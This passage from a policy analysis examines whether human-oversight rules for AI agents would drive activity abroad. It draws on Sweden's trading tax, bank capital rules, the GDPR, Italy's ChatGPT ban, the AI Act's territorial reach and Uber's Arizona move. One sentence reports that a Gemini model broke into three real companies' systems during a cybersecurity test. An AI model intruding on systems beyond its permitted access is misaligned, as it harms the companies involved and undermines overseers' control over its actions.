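Sweden's tax on share trading is a well-known case of business leaving a country. Share trading is a closer comparison to AI agents than lending is, because traders can send an order to another country almost at once. From January 1984, the buyer and the seller each paid 0.5% of a trade's value, or 1% in total. Sweden doubled the total to 2% in July 1986. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that a large proportion of trading then moved to London.

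Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, explain that Sweden's tax was easy to avoid because it applied to the services of Swedish brokers. A foreign investor who bought Swedish shares through a broker in London owed nothing. Britain charged its 0.5% tax for registering the new owner of a British share. A buyer who wanted legal ownership had to register no matter where the trade took place, so trading abroad did not avoid the tax. The British tax still led some investors to trade less or to buy untaxed substitutes.

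Campbell and Froot's figures on where investors traded the shares of large Swedish companies begin in 1988, when the tax was at its highest. On average, Stockholm handled 61% of the trading in each company's shares in 1988 and 52% in 1991. For Ericsson, the most actively traded company, it handled only 27% in 1988 and 23% in 1989. There are no comparable figures from before 1988, so the figures can't be used to measure how much trading left Stockholm when the tax began or when it doubled.

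The tax affected foreign and Swedish investors differently. Foreign investors could easily use a broker outside Sweden. The legal tax on a purchase and sale of Swedish shares was 2% in both 1987 and 1990, but large American institutions paid an average of 1.36% in 1987 and 0.26% in 1990. Their total trading in Swedish shares seems to have fallen only marginally, so their leakage rate was probably close to 100%.

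Swedish investors could avoid a Swedish broker only by setting up a company or residence abroad, and Sweden charged three times the normal tax on money they moved out for the purpose. Campbell and Froot conclude that these investors were more inclined simply to trade less. Foreigners and Swedes faced the same tax on the same shares, but Swedes had a higher cost of moving, T. In the terms used for agents, foreigners therefore mostly displaced their trading, while Swedes mostly abandoned it.

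Other laws can make it hard to leave. Barr and Sellin report in *Throwing sand in the gears*, an analysis from Sweden's central bank, that the move offshore became especially evident after Sweden lifted its controls on moving capital abroad. Lifting the controls made leaving easier, although the tax had not changed.

In 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt, at much lower rates. Turnover in the money market, where investors trade short-term debt, fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. Barr and Sellin attribute much of the fall to the tax. Campbell and Froot found that investors could switch to untaxed substitutes within Sweden, so they did not need to go abroad. The government abolished this part of the tax after fifteen months.

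Sweden halved the tax on stocks in January 1991 and abolished it that December. In 1992 Stockholm's average share of trading recovered only from 52% to 56%, though for stocks that foreigners could own it rose from 40% to 50%. Some of the trading in London may have been there for reasons other than the tax, and some may have stayed because buyers and sellers had become used to finding each other there. One year of figures after abolition is not enough to separate these two explanations.

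The Swedish figures also show that leakage can take years to develop. American institutions kept finding ways around an unchanged tax from 1987 to 1990. A regulator who measured leakage in the first year of an oversight rule might therefore find little and wrongly conclude that there would never be much.

A tax on trading does not always send business abroad. Coelho, who studied more recent financial transaction taxes, found that trading no longer seems to typically move across borders, because traders have more ways to avoid a tax without moving. High-frequency traders, whose computers make many very quick trades, responded by far the most strongly. A charge on every trade affects them most, just as reviewing every decision would most affect agents that make many low-value decisions.

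### Two ways to reduce leakage

Bank regulators have cooperated to try to close the gap that Aiyar and colleagues measured. Basel III, the international agreement on bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, lets a country raise capital requirements by up to 2.5 percentage points during a lending boom. Under an arrangement called reciprocity, other countries' regulators apply the same increase to their own banks' lending in that country. For example, if Britain raised its requirement, the German regulator would apply the increase to a German bank's London branch, so the branch would have no advantage over British banks.

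The British studies support the reasoning behind reciprocity, since branches did take up lending, partly because of competition between unrelated banks. But the studies do not show that reciprocity works, because their data end in 2007, before Basel III. Aiyar and colleagues only predicted that it would eliminate leakage through branches.

Reciprocity also works only if a second regulator has similar powers over the firms that would gain business. It could not have stopped the shift in American mortgages, because the lenders that gained business there were not banks. For AI agents, reciprocity would require other countries to have their own oversight rule, or at least the legal power to enforce another country's.

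The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) instead places the duty on the brokers through which algorithmic trading firms usually reach American stock exchanges. Since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in 2010, brokers have had to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset financial limit or appear to be mistakes, and brokers must keep the checks under their own control. If a trading firm moves its staff and computers to another country, its orders for American exchanges still have to pass these checks.

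The rule did not prevent one of the best-known accidents in automated trading. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate, and in 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule. Knight failed to comply while operating in a regulated market, and there was no sign that activity had moved to a less-regulated one. A single case cannot show whether the rule made such accidents rarer or moved risky trading to other markets.

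Its design is still useful for agents. The checks are automatic, so they add little cost or delay to each order, and C and Q stay low. They also apply wherever the trader is, so a trader can't avoid them by moving abroad. But they work only because there are few ways onto an exchange. An agent that makes card payments must use a payment company, which could run similar checks. An agent that ranks job applicants on its owner's computer may not pass through any point where checks could be run.

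### What carries over to agents

The financial evidence applies best to agents that share the features that made lending and trading move. Foreign branches could replace British banks because they offered the same product to the same customers. Non-banks lacked the deposits they needed to replace American banks in jumbo loans. For an agent, the equivalent question is whether someone the rules don't cover can do the same work for the same client without anything that only a covered firm has, such as a licence, confidential records or staff on site.

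Ownership also matters. In Britain, the branches with a regulated sister company responded most strongly. Larkfield's work for clients outside the EU resembles the American institutions' trading in Swedish shares, because a sister company abroad could take over that work cheaply. Its work for EU clients is more like the Swedish investors' trading, because the AI Act would still cover it.

Two other features of finance do not apply to agents, and either difference could make leakage higher for agents than it was for British banks. Banks and brokers need a licence, so regulators know who they are and new competitors cannot enter quickly, whereas most firms need no licence to run an agent. A lender also needs money for each additional loan, and often local knowledge of the borrower, while an agent's operator can take on more work by renting more computing power.

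The foreign branches' home regulators usually required capital of at least 8%, so lending that moved to these branches still had some protection. By contrast, an AI agent that moves outside an oversight rule may have no human supervision.

A firm that already supervises its agents well has less reason to move than a careful bank did. An oversight rule adds little cost for such a firm, whereas a rise in capital requirements made lending more expensive even for careful banks.

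The largest gap is in the data. Aiyar and colleagues had quarterly figures for each bank's lending, by industry, and the exempt branches reported their lending too, so the data covered both regulated and exempt lending. Nobody keeps comparable records of the decisions that agents make without human review, inside or outside the EU, so neither half of the leakage rate can be measured.

Until such records exist, an analyst can use the financial results to test how much a conclusion depends on leakage. The rule in the earlier example cuts unreviewed decisions inside the perimeter by 600 a day. The net reduction would be 480 if leakage were 20%, the lower of the two figures from the mortgage simulation, and 400 if it were a third, as in Britain. It would be close to zero if firms could leave as easily as foreign investors left Stockholm's brokers. If the rule would be worthwhile at 480 but not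 at 400, it needs better evidence before anyone adopts it to reduce unsupervised autonomy.

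## How far activity moved under data protection law

Financial rules mostly bind firms that need a licence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is closer to an oversight rule for AI agents because it covers almost every organisation that uses personal data.

Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep the data secure, report breaches within 72 hours, and give people copies of their data or delete it when they ask. These duties also apply to firms outside the EU that handle EU residents' data, such as a Canadian online shop that ships to the EU (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

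A firm that wants to keep its European customers therefore gains little by moving abroad. It may gain more by making a company outside the EU responsible for its other customers' data, because the GDPR then usually stops covering that data. Larkfield, the invented recruitment group, has the same choice with its overseas clients.

GDPR research offers nothing as precise as the leakage rate for British banks, but it does show which responses were common.

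### European firms stored less data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026) conducted the largest study of how firms' use of data changed, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They obtained records for 2015 to 2021 from a large cloud provider, which rents out storage and computing power over the internet. Using difference-in-differences, they compared about 16,300 firms that had used only European data centres before the GDPR with about 16,400 that had used only American ones. They matched firms by industry and earlier cloud use, and ended the main comparison in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic.

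In the GDPR's first year, European firms stored about 13% less data than the American trend would predict, and in the second year 26% less. The gap in computing grew from 8% to 15%. Because these gaps are measured against the American trend, European firms' storage may still have grown, only more slowly than in America.

The gap also does not show that any data moved. A firm might have stopped collecting some data, deleted it, sent it to another provider or lost business to a foreign rival. Only the last two could be displacement, and only if the data ended up beyond the GDPR's reach. Demirer and colleagues did not measure data there, so their study gives no leakage rate.

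They did check several places where the missing data might have gone:

- **Other cloud providers.** Among firms that seemed to use only one provider, the fall in data was still 26%. This check is imperfect, because the market research behind it correctly identified only about 65% of the provider's actual customers.
- **Firms' own servers.** Start-ups rarely have their own servers, so they had less scope to move data there. Their stored data fell by more than average, about 42%. European firms were also less likely than American ones to stop using the provider altogether.
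- **Data centres abroad.** European firms that had kept all their data in Europe were no more likely to start storing data in other regions than American firms were to start storing it outside America.

For firms that operate in one region, most of the fall therefore seems to come from dropping the activity rather than moving it. The GDPR would still have applied to a European firm that moved its data to a server in Virginia.

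However, the main comparison excludes multinationals, which already had operations on both sides of the Atlantic and could have moved work most cheaply. The British banking evidence suggests that such firms respond most strongly, so the comparison could miss much of the displacement.

Stored data fell by about 40% in manufacturing, 25% in software and 18% in other services. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may find it easier to do without data because data matter less to their production. Similarly, firms that use an agent for a minor task might be quicker to switch it off under an oversight rule than firms that depend on one.

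### Why the cost gave firms little reason to leave

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much the GDPR raised firms' cost of using data. They could not observe compliance spending, so they modeled how firms combine data and computing, and inferred the cost from how far European firms shifted away from data, after allowing for prices and the trend among American firms. They estimated an average increase of 22%, with about 29% for the smallest firms and 14% for the largest.

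The effect on firms' total costs was much smaller. For software firms, data became 28% more expensive, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. Data and computing make up about 12% of a software firm's costs, so its total production costs rose by about 0.6%. Total costs rose by 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing.

A software firm with production costs of €10 million a year would thus pay about €62,000 more, and few firms would give up the European market to save that amount. The figure leaves out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer. Survey estimates of the total cost of compliance are $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. Even so, the GDPR raised the cost of each unit of output far less than the full-review rule in the Larkfield example, which added €2.60 to every decision. The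 small number of departures under the GDPR is therefore weak evidence of what firms would do under a rule that expensive.

### Why comparison groups are hard to find

Difference-in-differences works only if the rule does not affect the comparison group. Johnson explains that this is a problem for the GDPR because the law covers foreign firms that serve Europeans, and some international firms applied their new privacy practices to customers everywhere. The law also took effect across the EU at once, so a researcher could mistake any other shock to Europe's economy after May 2018 for an effect of the GDPR. The starting date is also unclear, because the EU passed the law in 2016 and some firms prepared early while others were late.

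Displacement also makes the rule's effect look larger than it is when activity moves to the comparison group. Suppose that, without the GDPR, a group of European firms and a similar group of American firms would each have stored 150 units of data. In every case below, the GDPR reduces European storage to 120, a true fall of 20%.

| | European firms | American firms | Measured gap | Leakage rate |
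|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 120 | 150 | 20% | 0% |
| American firms take over 10 units | 120 | 160 | 25% | 33% |
| American firms also cut back by 10 units | 120 | 140 | 14% | −33% |

The measured gap is largest when activity moves and smallest when foreign firms also follow the rule. A 26% gap could come from a large fall in Europe with no leakage or a smaller fall with some leakage. The leakage rate in the last row is negative because the rule reduced activity both inside and outside its perimeter.

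A study of AI agents would face the same difficulty. If American firms adopted European oversight practices, or took over work from European firms' agents, researchers could no longer use them to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

### Foreign firms often complied

A study of websites under the GDPR by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, which Johnson describes in his review, found that foreign sites with a small share of European visitors cut their vendors by more than sites that mainly served Europeans. Vendors are outside companies that supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and they often receive visitors' data. The study counted the vendors on each site as a French visitor would see it. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if firms had wanted above all to escape the GDPR, since those with few European customers should then have been the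 first to ignore it or leave.

Johnson and his colleagues attribute this to the way the GDPR sets fines. For example, two websites that each earn €1 billion worldwide both face a maximum fine of €40 million. If one earns €20 million in Europe and the other €800 million, the fine could cost the first twice its European revenue but the second only 5%. The first site has much less to gain from using Europeans' data freely. The AI Act's maximum fines work the same way and may have a similar effect on large foreign firms.

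Some firms extended their compliance to people the law did not protect. Peukert and colleagues visited websites from the United States and found that European sites with mainly European audiences also reduced the number of vendors for American visitors. Sites outside Europe cut back for Americans too, but those with few European visitors did so only slightly. The GDPR's effect abroad was therefore uneven, and it does not prove the broader theory that EU rules become global standards.

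Zhuo and colleagues found no effect of data protection law on the connections between the networks that make up the internet. Those connections might have changed if large amounts of data had moved out of Europe. But they carry all kinds of traffic, and growth in video could have hidden a shift in personal data, so the finding is only weak evidence that activity didn't move elsewhere.

Many firms that stayed did not fully comply. Several studies found that websites used fewer vendors or tracking cookies in May 2018 but returned to earlier levels within a few months. Johnson warns against attributing the whole rebound to the GDPR, because the industry was growing anyway. But regulators complained that many sites loaded cookies before visitors had consented, and they did not fine the industry until the end of 2020. Some research suggests that an advertisement sells for twice as much when the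 advertiser can track the visitor across sites. If tracking raises revenue that much and a fine is unlikely, a firm can gain more by staying and breaking the rule than by leaving.

### Abandonment and concentration

Much of the harm that economists attribute to the GDPR involved activity that stopped or passed to larger firms. Jia and colleagues found that venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell by 26% compared with the United States, with the largest falls among early-stage firms and those that relied on data. This looks like abandonment, but some of it could be displacement, because investors can easily invest in American firms instead. If they did, the 26% overstates the fall in Europe, for the reason shown in the table. Kircher and Foerderer found some evidence against displacement, as deals for American app start-ups also fell slightly.

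Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half. They compared the periods before and after the law took effect but had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, so other causes may account for part of the change. The missing new apps count as abandoned activity rather than relocation, because they were never made.

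In Britain, Koutroumpis and colleagues compared industries that received more attention from the data protection regulator with those that received less. In the more closely watched industries, 12% fewer firms entered the market and 13% more left it. Some customers of the firms that left probably went without, and others probably switched to surviving firms.

When customers switch to another firm that the rule also covers, activity becomes more concentrated rather than displaced. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites' use of vendors fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, while concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. The remaining vendors still had to obey the GDPR, so this shift does not increase the leakage rate, although it leaves websites dependent on fewer suppliers. An oversight rule could have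 the same effect if large suppliers of agents can build monitoring tools at a lower cost per customer than small ones.

Johnson mentions one clear case of displacement: Yom-Tov and Ofran found that clinical trials shifted from the EU towards countries with weaker data protection. A drug company that recruits patients in another country can still use the results to develop the same drug, so it keeps most of the value of the trial, whereas a website that leaves the EU market loses its European visitors.

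### Facebook's change of contract

The best-documented move was a change to Facebook's user contracts. Until 2018, users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR was about to cover people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. Facebook confirmed in April 2018 that it would change its terms the following month so that only Europeans kept their contract with the Irish subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*.

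Facebook had 370 million users in Europe and 1.52 billion in the other regions that the Irish company served, so the change removed GDPR coverage from about 80% of the 1.89 billion people who would otherwise have had it. LinkedIn made a similar change for its users outside Europe. The Law Society of Ireland's *Facebook's UK users shift from remit of Dublin HQ* (2020) reports that Facebook did the same for its British users after Brexit. However, British law still mirrored the GDPR at the time.

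This was regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, because Facebook kept the same users and service but changed which law applied. The change cost little, and the company lost no customers. An AI agent's operator could do the same if a rule depended on which company in a corporate group signs the contract.

The change may not have reduced anyone's privacy, since Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere. But the users lost the right to complain to the Irish regulator or courts, and Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, said Facebook would have more freedom in handling their data. The 80% therefore measures how many people lost the law's protection, not how much harmful use of data increased.

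### Choosing a regulator

Firms can also seek lighter enforcement without leaving the EU. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its headquarters. Johnson notes that firms may therefore prefer countries whose regulators they expect to be weak. The duties are the same throughout the EU, but a firm is less likely to be caught breaching them where the regulator is less active.

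It is hard to tell how many firms chose a headquarters for this reason. Facebook set up its Irish subsidiary in 2008, ten years before the GDPR applied, and benefited from Ireland's low corporate taxes. A count of technology companies in Dublin would therefore exaggerate the GDPR's influence.

Choosing where to put its European headquarters does not fully protect a firm from enforcement. Regulators in other countries keep some powers over it, and the French authority used separate national privacy laws to fine Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, even though both have their European headquarters in Ireland. In May 2023 the Irish regulator itself fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine at the time.

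### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over suspected breaches of the GDPR. The ban lasted until late April and let researchers observe how people respond when a regulator restricts an AI system.

Some Italians looked for ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and estimated that the ban raised Google searches about VPNs by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over that week. The paper also studied Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians who reached Tor through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while the number who used the ordinary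 ones hardly changed.

*Beyond Code* (2025) also reports that searches about VPNs rose during the ban and fell back once it ended. But a search doesn't prove that someone used a VPN, let alone used it to reach ChatGPT. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a later version of their study, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) call the evidence tentative and explain that they had no daily figures for VPN use.

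The later version also replaces an early finding that the ban halved one measure of Italian programmers' output for two days. With data on more than 36,000 programmers in four countries, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in output. Programmers may have got around the ban, but they could also have managed without AI or used GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that was based on OpenAI's models and remained available.

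The Italian case is evidence that individuals evaded the ban, but it doesn't provide a leakage rate. Companies may behave differently, since many forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices. The ban also removed a service, whereas an oversight rule would let firms keep using their agents under supervision. Firms would have less reason to evade such a rule if supervision were cheap.

### Article 22 and human review

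Article 22 of the GDPR is a limited oversight rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Marlow's agent rejects applicants by itself, so Article 22 probably already covers it, although Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet.

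Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Reviewing decisions only on request takes far less staff time than checking every one. If 1% of Marlow's 10,000 monthly applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the work would take 50 hours a month, compared with 500 for checking every application.

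European data protection authorities give an example close to Marlow's in their guidance. A business that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job may be able to show that it needs to fully automate the first round of screening. A firm with that option has little reason to move its agent abroad.

A firm can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. Under the guidance, a token reviewer is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Reviewers who approve whatever they see are also a problem under the AI Act.

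Another way to avoid Article 22 was to split the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. When a woman challenged SCHUFA after a lender refused her a loan, it argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that firms could otherwise get around Article 22, and people would have no protection at the stage that mattered most.

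The ruling makes it harder to avoid a duty by buying an agent's recommendations from someone else. If an employer hired an outside company to rank its applicants and nearly always followed the ranking, the law could treat that company as making the decision. This depends on how much weight the client gives the recommendation, so a lender or recruiter can respond by considering other evidence, or by keeping records that falsely suggest it did.

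There is little evidence on which response firms chose. Johnson points out that the GDPR's many duties took effect together, so most studies cannot isolate the effect of one article. To learn how firms responded to the SCHUFA ruling, a researcher would need to know how often lenders overruled the score before and after December 2023. If lenders reported more human involvement but overruled the score no more often, the ruling would probably have changed their paperwork more than their decisions.

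The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus", separately from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties. Under the proposal, a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argued that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change, though the draft is not final.

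The Commission's version would make it easier to use unsupervised agents inside the EU, which would reduce the incentive to move them elsewhere. Less activity might then leave the EU, but only because the law would allow more unsupervised decisions within the EU.

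## Checking for moves to another jurisdiction

Moving an agent abroad frees a firm from an oversight rule only if the move changes a fact that triggers the rule. An analyst can start by locating five things for each agent:

1. the developer, and the countries where it supplies the agent
2. the servers on which the agent runs
3. the deployer
4. the people who use the agent's output
5. the people its decisions affect

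The next step is to find which of these locations the law mentions and which the firm could change without losing its customers.

### Which locations trigger the AI Act

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the EU AI Act covers providers that supply an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The page shows the text before and after the 2026 amendments, which left these territorial conditions unchanged.

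Servers are not on the list, so a Dublin firm that runs its agent on rented computers in Virginia is still covered. Yew and colleagues expect some deployers to move servers anyway, because companies have long used server location to limit their liability. Google once argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply because its conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

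The output clause is aimed at outsourcing. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the example of a company in the EU that hires one abroad to do work with a high-risk system. The data leaves the EU and the results come back, but nobody has sold or used the system in the EU. The Act covers such cases to stop companies from getting around its rules, according to the recital.

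The table applies these triggers to Larkfield, which could hand work to an invented sister company in Nairobi.

| Who runs the agent | Where the jobs are | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield in Dublin, on servers in Virginia | Ireland | Yes, because the deployer is in the EU |
| Larkfield in Dublin | Kenya | Yes, because the deployer is in the EU |
| The Nairobi company, which sends the rankings to Dublin | Ireland | Yes, because people in the EU use the output |
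| The Nairobi company, whose recruiter reads the rankings and sends Dublin a shortlist | Ireland | Disputed |
| The Nairobi company, which sends nothing to the EU | Kenya | Probably not |

In the last case, the Nairobi company must run the agent itself. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, write that a company's role in a multinational group depends on who develops, supplies, controls and uses the system. If managers in Dublin still set the agent's criteria and decide when to switch it off, Larkfield may still be the deployer. Okoro and Radeljić also list group-wide dashboards as an unsettled question. If Dublin managers can see the Nairobi rankings on a shared screen, someone in the EU may be using the output.

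Work that moves to Nairobi is still regulated, because Kenya has its own data protection law and financial regulators. But Okoro and Radeljić find that such rules do not replace the AI Act's specific requirements.

### Does the firm have to intend the output for the EU?

Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", but Article 2 does not mention intent. In *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, written shortly before the Act was published, the lawyers Hickman and Harper (2024) concluded that Article 2, read literally, does not require intent. They imagined a British designer who uses AI to make a logo for a Moroccan customer. On their reading, if the customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there, the Act applies to the designer, even if the contract prohibited use in the EU.

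Bartylla reads the Act more narrowly in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*. He argues that it should not bind a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its system's output out of the EU. He would treat a deployer's knowledge that the output is used in the EU as intent, and he expects nearly all deployers to have that knowledge.

Bartylla also considers firms that use an agent abroad for their own purposes, without an EU client, when the decisions affect people in the EU. He proposes three tests for where the output is used:

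- If the system controls a physical place, such as the temperature in a server farm, the output is used there.
- If another EU law covers a similar risk, that law's territorial reach decides.
- In the few remaining cases, the location of the affected person decides.

Suppose someone living in Cork applies to the Nairobi company for a job in Kenya. A test based only on who bears the risk would bring the agent under the Act. Bartylla's approach would draw on laws such as the GDPR. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) summarises the GDPR as covering foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. An agency that advertised its services in Ireland might meet that condition, but one that only received an unexpected application probably would not.

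Article 2 also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union". If their presence alone brought a system under the Act, the Act would cover almost any agent whose decisions affected Europeans. Bartylla thinks it does not, because the European Parliament's original version applied only to systems already supplied in the EU, but no court has settled the question.

### When a person abroad acts on the output

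The disputed case in the table involves what Yew and colleagues call a human "wrapper". The agent ranks candidates, a recruiter in Nairobi reads the ranking, and she sends her own shortlist to Dublin. Larkfield could argue that its Dublin staff use the recruiter's decision, not the agent's output. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 22 was meant to stop circumvention, but they think a firm could still argue that, because of the recruiter's involvement, an AI system did not produce what reached the EU. A firm could make a similar argument if ordinary software converted the agent's output into something else before sending it on.

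Okoro and Radeljić disagree, arguing that people in the EU may still be using an output when it informs or supports a decision, so human review does not necessarily take the system outside the Act. They add that the Act has no detailed test and that official guidance is limited.

In the SCHUFA ruling, the court asked how strongly the lender drew on the credit score. That case concerned the GDPR, but a court might apply a similar test here. Under such a test, a recruiter who forwarded nearly every ranking unchanged would not take the agent outside the Act. A recruiter who read the applications and often disagreed with the rankings would give Larkfield a better argument, but Larkfield would then be paying for much of the review it had hoped to avoid.

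A smaller firm might still take the risk. If Larkfield had an even chance of losing the argument, its expected fine would be at most €0.6 million a year, compared with €2.6 million for full review. At the same odds, the multinational with a turnover of €2 billion would face an expected fine of up to €30 million.

A company can also comply by using human reviewers abroad, since neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies where overseers must work. If trained reviewers in Nairobi cost €10 an hour instead of €50, full review would cost Larkfield €0.5 million a year, plus €0.1 million for documentation. That is well below the €1.7 million cost of moving and giving up its EU clients. Larkfield would move the review jobs abroad and keep the agent under supervision.

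### Harm and enforcement across borders

A law that covers every use of an agent's output in its territory can still miss some of the harm there. Under Bartylla's first test, the output of an agent that cools a server farm outside the EU counts as used only at the farm, even if a mistake would cut off services that Europeans depend on.

Agents can also cause harm before anyone sells them. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed that a Gemini model broke into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The European Commission says its rules for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run. But legal scholars disagree about whether its AI Office can act against a model that is not yet on the EU market, because the AI Act is built around the supply of products.

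Even where the law clearly applies, the chance of being caught, p, may be low, because an Irish inspector cannot easily visit an office in Nairobi. Customers can partly make up for this. Okoro and Radeljić expect EU clients to demand test results, logs and evidence of human oversight from foreign suppliers, partly to meet their own legal duties. An analyst should therefore check whether the rule gives the domestic client a reason to ask for these. If the moved work has no domestic client, there may be no one in the EU with a reason to ask.

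### Competing predictions

Some scholars expect differences between countries to weaken regulation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply or evade it, and the government then decides whether to pursue them abroad. Companies can also withdraw from the market. Because governments compete for investment, companies can play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues read the US government's January 2025 order on AI, which rescinded several earlier safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to America.

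*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, warns of a "regulatory race to the bottom" in which developers move to countries with fewer restrictions. Marwala gives no data on how many have done so. A company that moved its laboratory would still be subject to the AI Act if it continued to supply the EU.

Other scholars expect the rules of large markets to spread to other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor, named this the "Brussels effect". In her account, companies follow a large market's strict rules everywhere when both leaving that market and making separate versions for different countries would cost too much. In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought parts of the draft AI Act would spread this way, especially the requirements for high-risk systems sold by large American companies.

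Lancieri and colleagues accept that the effect exists, citing Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU rule required them, but they think it unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They expect something less extreme than a general race to deregulate. Under this "strategic fragmentation", governments would keep control of what matters most to them and cooperate selectively on the rest.

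The effect of an oversight rule on agents depends largely on which part of oversight it requires. A supplier develops a stop button and a monitoring screen once, and removing them for Kenyan customers would save little. Human review adds a cost to every decision it covers. In Larkfield's case, that cost is €2.50 with reviewers in Dublin or €0.50 with reviewers in Nairobi. The Nairobi company could therefore get an agent with a stop button through the Brussels effect, but still have a reason not to pay anyone to watch the screen, because of the cost of labour. Both theories could be partly right, and counting the products sold with oversight tools would not show how often people use those tools.

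### Uber's move to Arizona

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because they also act without a person controlling each step, and the rules for them vary between American states. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without California's special permit, which 20 other companies had. According to *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016), Uber argued that it did not need the permit because its cars could not continuously drive themselves. After a week of negotiations, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles moved to revoke the registrations of all 16 cars. It invited Uber to apply for a permit, but Uber refused and sent its cars to Arizona by truck the next day.

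Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* that Arizona required no special permit for self-driving cars. Its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly courted Uber by saying, "California may not want you, but we do." This is an example of the competition between governments that Lancieri and colleagues describe.

The cost of human supervision does not explain Uber's move to Arizona. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reported that Uber had planned to put two people in the front seats of each car in San Francisco. The dispute was about whether the cars needed a permit. In the exit condition, C may have been small, but even a small C can make leaving worthwhile in a case like this, because T was little more than the cost of transport and Uber could test its cars without access to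 California's roads.

Uber's move to Arizona does not give a leakage rate, because Uber already had self-driving projects there and, as Fortune (2016) noted, might have been planning to test there anyway. The industry also did not abandon California. The state had issued 62 permits for tests with a person in the car by January 2019, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a later crash involving an Uber test car in Arizona.

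On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, so it relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene.

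The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

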